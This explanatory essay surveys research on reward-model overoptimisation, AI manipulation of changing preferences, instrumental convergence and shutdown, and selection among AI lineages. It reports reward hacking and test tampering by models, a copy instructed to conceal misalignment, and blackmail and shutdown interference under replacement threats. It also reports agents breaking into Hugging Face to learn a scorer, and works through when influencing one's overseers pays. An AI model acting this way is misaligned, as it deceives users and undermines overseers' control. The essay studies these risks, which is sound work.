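In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a proxy for human judgement before the results get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

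They measured the distance moved by d, the square root of a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the original and the optimised system are to give each answer. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears away. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

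Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and each contributes half of the variation, only about half of an apparent gain is real. Optimisation would then achieve less than the scores suggest, but with the usual bell-shaped noise the true value would still keep rising. The gold score fell, so either the noise had some other shape or the system was finding answers that the reward model consistently overrated.

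Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a proxy more, though Gao and colleagues tested this only briefly and with models that are now very old.

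Later work has found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly to fit the raters' comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

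How much do more ratings help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If a developer has few comparisons, moving the system further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found a close fit, although for their smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They also note that averaging several reward models, or scoring cautiously where the data are thin, can reduce the damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*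 (2026) uses a similar model of choosing among outcomes and is more pessimistic. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, an agent that optimises a flawed objective over a large enough set of outcomes will very probably do catastrophically badly.

The experiments by Gao and by Aouad used a large model in place of human judgement, so the curves show only how well a small model imitates a large one. They do not measure the gap between what raters prefer and what benefits the user. More ratings would not close that gap, because even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their oversights.

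### When the system can change what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can neglect what a person values but cannot change those values. An assistant that talks to someone every day may be able to change them, and researchers have begun to measure how far such influence goes. But if people's preferences change, it is unclear which preferences a system should satisfy, and this problem of definition arises before any measurement.

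*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem out formally. In the standard model of decision-making, a system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and one fixed function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The paper adds θ, the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. An action can now change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own scoring function R_θ. The same step can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another.

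In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score this at −100. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each further helping at +100. Suppose the system goes by what Bob thinks at each moment, and doing nothing scores zero. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

so converting Bob is the best policy whenever H is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. They also prove a more general result. In a simple class of cases where a change of mind is permanent, if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the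 change.

The person could instead judge the outcome at the end. People often see things more clearly in retrospect, but the system can influence their judgment. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that she is more satisfied in the end if it soothes her worries about her health than if it nags her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. The Alice who asked for help might be horrified, but her earlier opinion doesn't count under this standard. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings resembles this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The system then has a reason to win raters over by any means that works, including flattery.

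Following people's original preferences also causes problems. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was. This standard can also stop people from changing their minds. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would pull him back to his old beliefs whenever he began to doubt them.

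Going by hypothetical preferences, which may seem fairer, also has problems. If a system goes by what Bob would have come to want had the system never existed, it cannot count helping him think better than he would have alone as a benefit. The comparison also gets harder as AI becomes part of ordinary life, because nobody knows what a person's preferences would have been without it. If the system instead goes by what Bob would want if he were free of bias and confusion, someone has to decide what counts as bias. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and its harms come later.

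Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find serious flaws in all of them. One of the most cautious allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

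The same behaviour can count as help or as manipulation, depending on which of these standards is used. We cannot choose the standard from the numbers, because the calculation would be identical if Bob's system offered music lessons that he disliked at first and later loved, and most people would approve of that.

Updating the proxy is also a weaker remedy when people's preferences change. It relies on people noticing that they are losing something they value and saying so. If the system has changed what they value, they may look at the result and ask for more of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining the reward model may not help for this reason, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would confirm his new preferences.

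Isaac Asimov imagined a gentle version of this in his 1950 short story *The Evitable Conflict*. Four great Machines run the world economy under a law that forbids them to harm a human being. Small errors appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delayed canal, and certain managers lose their positions as a result. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that these managers belong to a movement against the Machines. The Machines now read their law as a duty to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. So they remove their opponents from influence with as little harm as possible, and tell nobody, because knowing would hurt people's pride. Calvin thinks this is wonderful and the politician she explains it to is horrified, but neither can check whether the Machines are right about what is good for humanity.

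### Understanding people and serving them

Wiener compared his machines to the genies and talismans of folklore, which grant wishes literally. Current language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and are much better at working out what people mean. If a factory owner asked one for as many bottles as possible, it would probably ask how many he could sell. One might therefore object that these warnings are about stupid machines, and that a system that understands people's intentions will not ruin them by taking their instructions too literally. Developers can also use this understanding in training, by having one model judge whether another has done what the user wanted.

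As the objection says, a system that understands people can avoid many of the omissions in a hand-written objective. But it can understand what someone wants without trying to provide it, as a swindler does. If satisfying the checker is easier than doing the job, training can make the system more likely to satisfy the checker without doing the job, because the reward strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Understanding people better then includes understanding better what the checker will accept. Using a model as the judge also makes that model's judgement the proxy for people's benefit.

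METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives direct evidence for this reply. METR gave models from several developers programming and AI research tasks, and some obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up. Unclear instructions are an unlikely explanation, because METR had checked that the tasks were clear by trying them on people and AI agents. The models showed awareness that users did not want this behavior, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. Their answers are a product of training, so they are weaker evidence about what guided the models during the task, but they do show that the models had the relevant knowledge.

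*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates knowing from doing in more detail. It measured how well models had learned what a code evaluator would accept, as distinct from what was correct, and how often they exploited the difference. Models visibly exploited the difference only after they had learned it. But one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had the highest score for this knowledge, 0.82, and exploited it less often than the other models trained to follow instructions. Its safety training may have held it back. That gives the objector some support, since training can also teach a system not to use what it knows.

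*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on small puzzle worlds with a visible score and a hidden aim that the designers also cared about. Without any training on the puzzles, the models did well on the score and poorly on the hidden aim. This is weaker evidence against the objection, because nobody can fairly blame a system for missing an aim that was hidden from it. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misreading the task, and a system that avoids harm for that reason may stop avoiding it once it understands the task better.

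Learning to exploit rewards may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models to reward hack, tested them for deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some other misaligned behaviour.

By 2026 the problem was serious enough to make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard measure, the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden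 source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate attempts designed to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It thinks the model's real abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on other test results and the general trend.

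An evaluator that trusted the automatic scores would have reached the highest of these figures. A customer or investor who relied on them would have given the model credit for work it had not done. METR avoided this mistake because it looked for cheating and its tasks had rules that made cheating fairly easy to define. Advice about a marriage or an illness has no hidden answer to copy and no list of forbidden strategies, so it is much harder to tell whether an assistant has helped someone or only satisfied them.

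The result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol wanted anything, or that it harmed any user. METR also notes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate of cheating in ordinary use may be quite different. But after two years of such evidence, it is hard to argue that a system will carry out an instruction as intended just because it can understand it.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught and reported incidents inside the company, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. If a developer trains its models until the monitor stops finding cheating, the monitor becomes another proxy.

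## Why a system with goals might protect its own support

A system can cheat on a test without caring whether anyone runs it again. But if training has also given it a goal, staying in operation will often help it achieve that goal. It would then have a reason to protect the support that keeps it running, even if no developer ever rewarded it for surviving.

### Survival as a means to other goals

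In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and prevent changes to their goals. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) called the general idea "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system with a goal in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the system still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Resources, better technology and greater intelligence also help with almost any goal. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for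 example, but most file them, whatever else they want from life, because failing to do so would interfere with their other plans.

Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so Bostrom thinks the survival of one particular copy may matter little to it as long as something with the same goals carries on. On this reasoning, a model might accept a successor that shares its goals but resist retraining that would change them.

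He also describes cases in which an agent would gain by changing its own goals. If others can verify its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will agree to deals they would otherwise refuse. A system that depends on people could therefore have a reason to become trustworthy instead of merely seeming so. But this works only if people can inspect its goals well enough to tell the difference, and at present they mostly can't.

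### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. A small decision tree shows how the proof works.

```
            ┌── switch off ──── OFF
  start ────┤
            └── stay on ───┬─── A
                           └─── B
```

Suppose a system can either switch off permanently or stay on and settle in one of two outcomes, A or B. Its goal could rank these three outcomes in six ways. Switching off is the best choice in two of those rankings, and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on led to nine possible outcomes instead of two, switching off would be best in only a tenth of the rankings.

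Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we reshuffle any goal's values among the states of the world in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals are best achieved by ending up somewhere else as by ending up switched off. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best result the system could get under each one. If each state's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while a system that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

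The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the system can see which one it is in, and that it always acts optimally. Its goal is a fixed score for each state. For the result about shutdown, only the average score over an unlimited future counts, so delays and temporary losses don't matter. Being off is a single state that the system cannot leave. "Most goals" means most reshufflings of these scores, each counted equally, even those a developer would be unlikely to produce.

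Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely let a system see everything, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but they expect their main conclusions to hold anyway. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal systems would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A long horizon also matters. A system that cares only about the next state compares OFF with the state it would reach by staying on, and if the values are random, neither has an advantage.

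### When people hold the switch

In the theorem, the system decides whether to switch off, but people make that decision for a system running in a developer's data centre. Such a system can stay on only by affecting what they do or by no longer needing them. It could earn their support by being useful. It could influence what they want, believe or do, so that they keep it running whether or not it is useful. Or it could find another source of what they supply, which, under Emerson's theory, would make it less dependent on them.

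Every AI system still depends on people for chips, power lines and repair. A system with long-range goals therefore has more reason to earn people's support or to influence those who give it. Such a system could treat people well without caring about them. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might promote human welfare for as long as this was the best way to reach its own goal, and stop as soon as it found a better one.

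Whether influence is worth the effort depends on how much longer it keeps the system running. Suppose a system produces one unit of what its goal values in each cycle, for example each month. If it only does its job, people renew their support after each cycle with probability 0.90. If it also spends a share c of its output on influencing them, the probability rises to 0.97. The expected number of cycles is 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of renewal, so the system lasts 10 cycles on average without influence and about 33 with it. Its expected total output is

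(1 − c) / (1 − p)

which is 10 without influence and 33.3 × (1 − c) with it. Influence therefore pays as long as c is below 0.70. The system could spend more than two-thirds of its effort on its supporters and still produce more in total than if it had simply done its job. Its customers, meanwhile, would be getting less than a third of the work.

A system that cares only about the current cycle has no reason to do this, because it would give up c now and gain nothing it cares about. Most systems with goals would fall in between. If each cycle counts γ times as much as the one before, total value becomes (1 − c)/(1 − γp), and the most the system should give up for influence changes as follows.

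| Weight γ on the next cycle | Largest share of output worth spending |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 64% |
| 1 | 70% |

The incentive is small until the system gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, and then it grows quickly.

A long horizon gives a system reason to protect its support only if the system's goal is about the world and needs its continued work. An assistant whose only goal is to answer the present question correctly is finished once it has answered. A system whose goal is for a disease to be cured would lose little by shutting down if its successor would work on the cure just as well. Bostrom makes the same point about copies.

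The system also needs an accurate picture of its supporters, including who decides and what would change their minds. Suppose people discover the influence in some fraction of cycles and withdraw their support whenever they do. If this happens in more than about 7% of cycles, the chance of renewal falls below 0.90, and influence doesn't benefit the system even if it takes no resources. A system that underestimated people's ability to notice could therefore lose their support sooner by trying to influence them.

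A system may gain more from honest service than from influence. Suppose that using 20% of its output to do the job better raised its chance of renewal to 0.98. It would last 50 cycles and produce 40 units, compared with about 27 if it used the same share for influence. A purely selfish system would then serve people well. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People can make honest service more worthwhile for the system by renewing support more reliably when service improves and withdrawing it more reliably when they find manipulation.

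Current systems meet these conditions only in part. A chatbot trained on single conversations gets no reward for anything that happens after the conversation ends, so training gives it little direct reason to care about what happens later. Agents that work for days on one task have longer horizons, because successful plans account for what could interrupt the work. These agents also read emails, instructions and code, from which they could work out who is in charge. Developers create these conditions because customers want systems that finish long jobs.

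### Random goals and trained goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. He supposes that people know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Given any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when there are more options or when one choice leads to another. The agent is then more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, allow more choices later and, in many decisions, keep its desires as they are. These biases can be modest. In one example with three options, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

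Gallow found no general bias towards survival or resources. An agent that wants more choices may still risk its life, as he shows with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also notes that people can help an agent satisfy its desires as well as threaten them, and that a world without people might offer the agent fewer choices.

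Gallow's results are a good reason to distrust arguments that assume we know nothing about a system's goals. They matter less when we know something about the goals, and Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some random thing. The influence calculation assumes that the system makes some progress toward its goal in every cycle it runs, which would often be true of useful systems but need not be true of a system with a random goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to complete as many research projects as possible has a reason to survive, because it can complete more of them if it keeps running.

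*The Basic AI Drives* also included protection of the system's own goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require even this, because by dropping a goal, an agent doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument is less helpful for predicting behaviour. A system that compares possible futures by its present goal will still tend to give low scores to those in which it abandons that goal.

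Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between what would be useful to a system and what the system will pursue, which Bostrom's definition combines. Money would help someone with many of their goals, but that doesn't mean they will rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an AI system could fail to pursue power that would be useful to it, or could pursue some power but not enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, since they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

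Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek power to the point of catastrophe. But a system can benefit itself at people's expense while seeking much less power than that. It might put a tenth of its effort into making itself hard to give up, without harming anyone badly or ever wanting to control anything. Thorstad's examples show that other values can restrain an agent, but some people who would never rob a bank still exaggerate on their CVs. How much a system restrains itself depends on how strongly its training has instilled those other values.

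His criticism of Turner's theorem is more damaging. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but his upbringing and ability to learn were never likely to produce the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of bad ways to reshuffle his values but hardly makes him more dangerous. Similarly, we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting the ways goals could be reshuffled.

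Thorstad also replaces the single OFF state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. A system that enters Dreamland can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either developers can make systems safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible system would regard its states as much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it also undermines the original argument, because the number of states would then be a poor predictor of what a system will choose.

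So the theorem is best read as a result about the structure of decisions, namely that staying on leaves more goals achievable. It does not give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. Thorstad may be too confident about what training provides. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good moral reasons. But METR found models that had cheated even though they disavowed cheating when asked, so a model's stated values are limited evidence of how it will act.

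### A system that is unsure what people want

A more constructive reply is to build systems that gain from letting people switch them off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed a robot that has the same goals as a person but is uncertain what those goals are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

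Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. If it acts, it expects (10 − 6)/2 = 2, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, and the person knows which case is real, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot then expects (10 + 0)/2 = 5. In general, with U as the value of the action to the person,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

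so waiting for a rational person is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better whenever the person's decision might change what the robot would have done. The off switch is useful to the robot because people's use of it carries information. Such a robot would also have a reason not to mislead the person, since a deceived person's decision would tell it less about what it wants to know.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is about the action's value and how often the person decides correctly. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking, and even a small risk that the person makes a mistake is a reason to go ahead without asking. In the example, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 8e. This falls below 2, the value of acting alone, when the person is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. A robot that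 knows much more than its supervisors might therefore see less reason to defer to them, just when they find its work hardest to check.

The possible human preferences the robot considers also have to include what people really care about. If they don't, the robot can become confident in a wrong answer and treat people's objections as mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible preferences remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

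People's preferences may also change, but in the game U is fixed before the robot does anything. A system that could change Bob so that he approves of the action, as in the example of Carroll and colleagues, could then wait for his permission and get it. The reasoning also applies only to a system whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences. If training has given it another goal, knowing whether people approve only helps it predict what they might do next.

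### Behaviour under threat of replacement

The best-known experiment on self-protection is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Its instructions gave it a goal that the company no longer shared. Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

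The researchers then varied the scenario. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models behaved safely. With the threat alone, some models resorted to blackmail, even when the replacement would have the same goal. A purely instrumental explanation doesn't easily account for this, since a model that pursued only its goal would have little reason to resist being replaced by one that shared it. The models may instead have been imitating the many stories in their training data in which a threatened machine fights back.

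Blackmail is an attempt to influence a supporter, so the experiment shows that models can connect a threat to their operation with a person whose mind they might change. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. Anthropic described the scenarios as artificial because they put the compromising facts directly in front of the model and left it few other options. It also said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it said it was in a test.

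*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) repeated the blackmail scenario with 10 models and 66,600 samples. Without any countermeasure, the average blackmail rate was 38.73%. When the model could report its concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%. So most of the blackmail depended on the model lacking a better option. This fits the instrumental account fairly well, because an agent that uses influence as a means should give it up when an easier means is available.

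Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a more general criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into what the animals did. They asked for control conditions, clearer hypotheses and more caution with words such as "wants". The variations in Anthropic's experiment partly meet these requests, but they do not establish why the models acted as they did.

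How often a model interferes with its own shutdown can depend heavily on its instructions. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In Palisade's first reports, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and the interference disappeared when they stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task. In later tests with more models, Palisade still found some interference despite explicit instructions. The rates varied greatly with the wording, including how strongly it presented the shutdown as a threat to the model's survival.

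If a model keeps a computer running to finish its mathematics problems, it is using survival as a means to an end, but only for a few minutes and for a task someone gave it. This is very different from caring whether it will still be in use next year. All these tests also used models that developers have since replaced several times, and made the threat obvious. We can learn little from them about a system that protects its support slowly, by making itself pleasant or hard to do without.

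### What the agents in the July 2026 incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had threatened the agents with replacement or planted an incriminating email for them to find. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 took part in the attack.

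The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. After investigating on site for six days, METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer, the software that marked their work, had been built. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents developed a method of cheating that worked across the benchmark, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

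On this evidence, the agents were pursuing a score, and survival does not appear to have been their main motive. The incident supports the account of proxies more directly than the idea that systems protect themselves. But it is relevant to one condition for influence, which is an accurate model of whoever makes the decisions. Without instructions to do so, hundreds of agents put sustained effort into learning how they were judged. The judge in ExploitGym was a program, but if agents put the same effort into working out what satisfies a customer or a manager, much of it would look like good service.

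noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which makes the evidence about the agents' actions and motives less reliable. The agents also did not all behave alike, and the investigators' full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A reader commenting on the report criticises OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

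The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, including the motives behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. An agent that learned to value its score and an agent that learned to value staying in use could behave the same way for a long time, because a good score usually keeps a system in use.

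## When dependence on people favours machines that benefit them

An AI system can also spread without valuing a score, its own survival or anything else, if people keep and copy it. Butler hoped machines would be kind to us because they needed us. Selection could produce something like that kindness, but only if people give more support to systems that help them than to those that don't.

### Selection without a goal

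Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, pass on some of their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. It doesn't require genes or even life, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out.

AI development can meet all these conditions. Developers create variation by trying different data, rewards and instructions. A successor inherits weights, training methods or text from an older system. Some versions are copied more than others, because a company runs one on thousands of servers and deletes another. Some developers already use evolution as a method. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes repeated rounds of variation and selection that improve prompts and whole models.

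The arithmetic of selection is simple. If version A leaves w_A copies in each cycle of training and deployment and version B leaves w_B, A's share of all copies changes from q to

q′ = q·w_A / (q·w_A + (1 − q)·w_B)

A version that starts with 1% of the copies will be in the majority after 49 cycles if each of its copies leaves 10% more copies per cycle than each of its rival's. At four cycles a year, that takes about 12 years. If each leaves twice as many, it takes seven cycles.

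An AI system can benefit from a habit that nobody chose. Suppose a coding assistant writes programs that it can maintain easily but that rival assistants have difficulty maintaining. Its customers switch less often, so its developer earns more, runs more copies and builds the next version from this one. The habit benefits the assistant and its later versions but harms customers by making it harder to switch, although neither the developer nor the assistant intended that.

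Farmer and Belin raised this concern in 1991, when they described early artificial life-forms as depending on people to reproduce and evolve. According to Lo and Zhao's summary of their essay, Farmer and Belin thought this symbiosis could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves, and wanted people to shape that evolution early. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks emphasised competition among developers, which can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources.

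*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) asks when AI systems could undergo full Darwinian evolution, in which selection can act on their components, learning rules and conditions of use. Such systems could evolve much faster than animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, explains that they could pass on traits acquired during use and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Stuff compares this with bacteria, which pick up genes from one another. A language model might work out which ability it lacks, find code that supplies it, and add that code to itself.

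Fast borrowing also makes lineages less distinct than species. If rival developers copy a profitable habit within months, it spreads through the industry, and the lineage that had it first soon loses the advantage it gave. The same would be true of a habit that benefits people.

### People as breeders

The philosopher Maarten Boudry offers the reassurance that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* sets out the comparison. Breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies, so selection has made dogs suit us. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam and choose their own mates. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, so selection should serve the developers' purposes. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry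 says that AI wants "nothing much".

Müller and his co-authors similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment outside their control. They accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. Boudry accepts that escaped systems could be dangerous, and *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, says that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies. The two sides disagree mainly about how close this danger is, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) puts it further off than Müller and his co-authors do.

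In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. Müller and colleagues concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. An escaped copy would also need chips and electricity that somebody pays for, and developers still decide which models run on a large scale. Boudry therefore seems right about the present. But a system that still depends on people could also benefit itself in ways that harm them.

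Breeders select the animals that pass their tests, which may not be the animals they want. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use the model 100 million times a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Butler had this kind of mistake in mind when he wrote that human selection is fast but fallible.

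The breeder's interests may also differ from everyone else's. Human Progress mentions pit bulls and rottweilers, which people bred for aggression, as proof that domestication follows the breeder's desires. A dog bred to bite strangers may suit its owner but harm other people. With AI, the breeder is a company that has to compete. If it drops a profitable version because of a harm that customers don't notice, it may lose business to a company that keeps a similar one.

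Better control over copying would help with some of this. Müller and his co-authors want that control to be centralised and, in the institute's words, "absolute and complete". This is hard to imagine in an industry of competing companies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose checking whether a model and the software around it can already replicate, vary and pass on changes. But even a regulator with complete control over copying would still have to decide which systems should be copied.

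### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's preprint has the most detailed model of when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy in a lineage either helps people or is "self-directed". Helping uses up a fraction c of the resources a copy could have put into making more copies, while a self-directed copy puts all of them into copying. The lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that help.

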